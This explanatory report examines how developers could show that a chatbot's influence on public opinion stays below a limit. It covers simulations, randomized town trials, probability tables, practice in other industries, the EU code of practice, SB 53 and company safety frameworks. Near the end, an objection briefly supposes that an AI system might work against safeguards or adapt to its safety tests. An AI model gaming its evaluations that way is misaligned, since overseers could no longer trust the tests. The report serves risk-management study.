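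The proof is not available when language models simulate the population. The developer can only run many combinations of settings and report how much the results vary. The simulation also assumes that people respond to arguments as the language model does. An outside team should be able to repeat the runs from the published settings.

In either case, the developer has to show not only the calculation but also that the conditions hold and will keep holding. A usage cap can enforce the condition on attention, but the evidence on susceptibility has to come from trials.

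### Showing that real influence stays below a limit

The strongest claim is the one the developer wants to make, that the chatbot will not move real opinion by 5 points. To support it, the simulation would need a record of correct forecasts on several topics, made before the results were known and covering the effect on people who do not use the chatbot. The top of its uncertainty range, not just its best estimate, would also have to be below the 5-point limit.

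A more direct test would be to release the chatbot in randomly chosen towns before others. A survey of everyone in those towns would include people who never use the chatbot but talk to those who do. Suppose that changes in average opinion vary between towns with a standard deviation of 3 points, including survey error. If the true shift is 2 points, about 13 towns in each group would give the developer an 80 percent chance of showing, with 95 percent confidence, that the shift is under 5 points. If the true shift is 4 points, the developer would need about 110 towns in each group.

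People in different towns also talk online, which would spread the effect to the comparison towns and make it look smaller than it is. The trial would miss effects that take years to appear. Still, it would be much better evidence than any simulation result so far. The simulation would then have the smaller role of extending the trial's findings to topics and conditions that the trial did not cover.

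### Adding likelihoods to the scenarios

None of this gives the probability that the chatbot exceeds its limit. Touzet and colleagues, most of whom work at the nonprofit SaferAI, define risk modeling as combining scenarios, which trace the steps from a cause to a harm, with estimates of that harm's likelihood and severity. They find that AI researchers and developers mostly build scenarios and estimate risks separately.

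In the running example, the developer could try several values for each uncertain input and give each value a probability. The table shows the resulting shifts in points, with invented probabilities in parentheses:

| Susceptibility | Attention 5% (25%) | Attention 10% (50%) | Attention 20% (25%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 (25%) | 1.6 | 3.1 | 5.9 |
| 0.5 (50%) | 2.4 | 4.5 | 8.3 |
| 0.6 (25%) | 3.5 | 6.5 | 11.5 |

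If the two inputs are independent, the chance of a shift above 5 points is 37.5 percent, even though the value in the middle of the table is a reassuring 4.5 points. The average shift is 5.1 points.

The inputs might also be related, for example because a public that is easy to persuade comes to rely more on chatbots. If susceptibility and attention were always low together and high together, the chance of exceeding the limit would fall to 25 percent, but the chance of the worst outcome (11.5 points) would rise from about 6 to 25 percent. A developer that reported only the chance of exceeding the limit would make the more dangerous situation look safer.

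The probabilities would have to come largely from expert judgment. Touzet and colleagues describe a study in which Malcolm Murray, one of their co-authors, showed cybersecurity experts tasks that a language model could solve. The experts then estimated how likely attackers using such a model would be to succeed at one step of an attack. A panel of persuasion researchers could similarly estimate susceptibility from trial results. They would still be guessing about effects on a whole country, but the developer could at least report how widely their guesses differed.

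### How five industries combine tests and probabilities

Touzet and colleagues compared risk modeling in five industries and found that all of them use both fixed requirements and estimates of likelihood:

| Industry | Fixed scenarios or requirements | Estimates of likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | A plant must withstand set accidents, such as a broken coolant pipe | Yearly chance of core damage, and of radiation reaching the public |
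| Aviation | An aircraft must still climb if an engine fails at the worst point of takeoff | Ratings of how likely and how severe each hazard is |
| Cybersecurity | Severity scores for known flaws | Expected yearly losses in money |
| Finance | Stress tests | Value at risk and related measures |
| US Navy submarines | Verifiable evidence that the hull is watertight and the boat can recover from flooding | Only for new technology, such as lithium-ion batteries |

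The nuclear industry learned that it needs both fixed accident tests and probabilistic methods. The fixed tests dealt poorly with combinations of small failures, such as the one that caused the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. Probabilistic methods from a 1975 study handled such combinations better, but regulators kept the fixed tests as a minimum that every plant has to meet, however unlikely the accidents they cover.

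The submarine program is the strictest of the five. It does not certify a boat based on probabilities, because nobody can verify them. By that standard, the developer's 4.5 points would not count, but a usage cap might, because an inspector can check in the developer's logs whether it works.

Touzet and colleagues conclude that AI also needs both approaches, and that developers should have to prove that the most severe harms cannot happen. They call for research into systems whose safety is provable, because nobody can yet prove this for today's AI systems. Provable safety would help less with influence on opinion than with most other risks, because even a developer that could prove exactly what its chatbot will say would not know how people will react.

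They also outline a possible division of labor in which developers estimate the risk, independent experts audit the estimate, and a regulator compares it with a limit set in advance. This would settle the first step of the developer's safety case in advance, since the developer would no longer choose its own limit.

Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that researchers have yet to work out how to combine test results, usage data and incident reports into a single estimate, or how to add up different risks. In some fields, an organization can accept one risk if it has reduced another by at least as much. But it is hard to say how much protection against cyberattacks would make up for a 2-point shift in opinion. Ziosi and colleagues list manipulation among the diffuse harms to society, which may not be comparable with deaths or money.

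### What the European code asks for

The European Union comes closest to requiring an estimate of influence. Its AI Act requires companies with the most advanced general-purpose AI to assess and reduce serious risks. They can comply by following a voluntary code of practice published in July 2025, which Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have signed. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires signatories to always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

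The code defines harmful manipulation as the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" by targeting large populations or important decision-makers. This clearly covers a chatbot that a foreign government uses to sway voters, but it is less clear whether it covers a chatbot that favours one side by accident, since nobody has a strategy.

For each risk, signatories must write scenarios, test the AI system, and estimate the probability and severity of harm. The code lists simulations among the possible methods. It also accepts estimates in words, such as "moderate", so a developer can comply without calculating any shift in opinion.

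Several of the code's requirements would expose weaknesses in the running example:

- **Limits.** Signatories must define measurable risk levels in terms of what the AI system can do. They may add estimates of risk, so the 5-point limit could supplement a limit on persuasive ability but not replace it.
- **Safety margin.** The margin must take account of uncertainty in the assessment, including how accurate similar assessments have been in the past. Simulations of AI influence have no such record, which is a good reason for a wide margin. Ziosi and colleagues note that developers' own policies often have no margin at all.
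- **Validity.** Tests must be reproducible, and their results must hold outside the test. Simulated voters have most trouble with the second requirement.
- **Breaking points.** Before release, the developer must tell the EU's AI Office under what foreseeable conditions its reasons for considering the risk acceptable would no longer hold. An attention share above 11 percent would be one of them.

Signatories must also bring in qualified outside evaluators, unless the AI system is no riskier than one that has already passed or they search early and find nobody suitable. After release, signatories must give some independent evaluators free access, and can normally delay the publication of findings by no more than 30 business days. This is better protection than outside reviewers usually have. Ziosi and colleagues cite research showing that in many supposedly external audits, the developer chose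 and paid the auditor, set the scope and could sometimes block bad results.

Much of the detail is unsettled. According to CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*, a taskforce of signatories has discussed how companies should identify manipulation scenarios and whether to combine their forecasts.

### California's law and the companies' policies

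California's frontier AI law, SB 53, has applied since January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. As signed in September 2025, the law defines catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage, so it does not cover a gradual change in public opinion.

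Of the three companies, Google DeepMind has gone furthest in its own policy. Google DeepMind (2025) announced a threshold for harmful manipulation that September, two months after the European code came out. The *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April, keeps the threshold but marks it as "exploratory". An AI system reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations, and severe harm can reasonably be expected to result.

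Google DeepMind's policy treats manipulation as misuse, so it covers people who exploit the AI system but not a chatbot with an accidental bias. It also requires a safety case only once a system has reached the threshold. The developer in the running example argues that its chatbot is not capable of serious harm, and under this policy it could make that argument in an ordinary risk assessment.

Google DeepMind may also consider what competitors' systems can do. If a similar product with weaker safeguards is already on the market, the company may judge the added risk to be low. This reasoning works badly for influence on opinion, because biases in the same direction add up across products. An outside review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls the latest version of the framework an improvement but criticizes its reliance on internal judgment.

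Google DeepMind uses experiments with people as evidence. One study it described (Google DeepMind, 2026) recorded participants' attitudes, then randomly assigned them to a comparison group without AI or to one of two groups in which an AI system was steered differently. The researchers then measured participants' attitudes again, along with their behavior. They assessed how well the AI system manipulated people and how readily it tried. These results could help a developer choose realistic inputs for a simulation.

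In April 2025, by contrast, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks its framework tracks. The first version, from December 2023, had included it, and in 2024 OpenAI rated GPT-4o's written persuasion as borderline medium risk. OpenAI said it would instead deal with persuasion through rules for its models' behavior, restrictions on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. Anthropic's policy of May 2025 had formal thresholds for dangerous weapons and AI research but none for persuasion, though its usage rules banned influence campaigns. Because both companies signed the European code, they still have to assess manipulation for the European market.

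### Objections to the borrowed methods

Some critics doubt that safety cases suit AI. Engineers developed them for mature technology, and Ziosi and colleagues note that they become less useful when risks are numerous, poorly defined or hard to model. The AI Security Institute sees the wide disagreements among researchers as a reason to write and publish draft safety cases early, so that others can find the gaps. The developer's safety case gives some support to this view, because setting out its seven steps exposes gaps that can't be seen from the figure of 4.5 points alone, although finding them helps only if somebody can then refuse the release.

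The safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argues that writing safety cases makes people reason worse, and that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that in established industries, a safety case is a way of gathering evidence throughout a system's life. They think AI developers have copied only the last part of the practice. Aircraft are safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout the design, and the tests before release are only part of the evidence. Similarly, a proper safety case for a chatbot would cover how the developer chose its training data and who approved its instructions on political topics. A simulation run just before release cannot replace those records.

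Another objection is that safety engineering deals mainly with complicated machines such as aircraft, which do not try to pass their tests, whereas an AI system or its users may actively work against the safeguards. Banking is a better comparison in this respect, because supervisors have long dealt with banks that adjust their estimates and portfolios to suit the rules. But an AI system, unlike a bank's loans, might itself adapt to the test.

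A more basic weakness of the comparison with banking is that supervisors wrote their guidance for banks' calculations, so applying it to simulated populations is an analysis rather than an established practice. Garcia-Lorite and Merino, and Nagaraj and Lee, have adapted banks' methods to language models and AI agents, but they studied how the AI behaves, not forecasts of public opinion.

Feakins and colleagues argue that developers often justify safety cases by pointing to their use in other industries, and that this justification fails if developers leave out the methods those industries rely on. Similarly, if a developer calls its simulation a stress test but writes the scenario, chooses the limit and decides on the release by itself, the experience of bank supervisors is no reason to trust the result.
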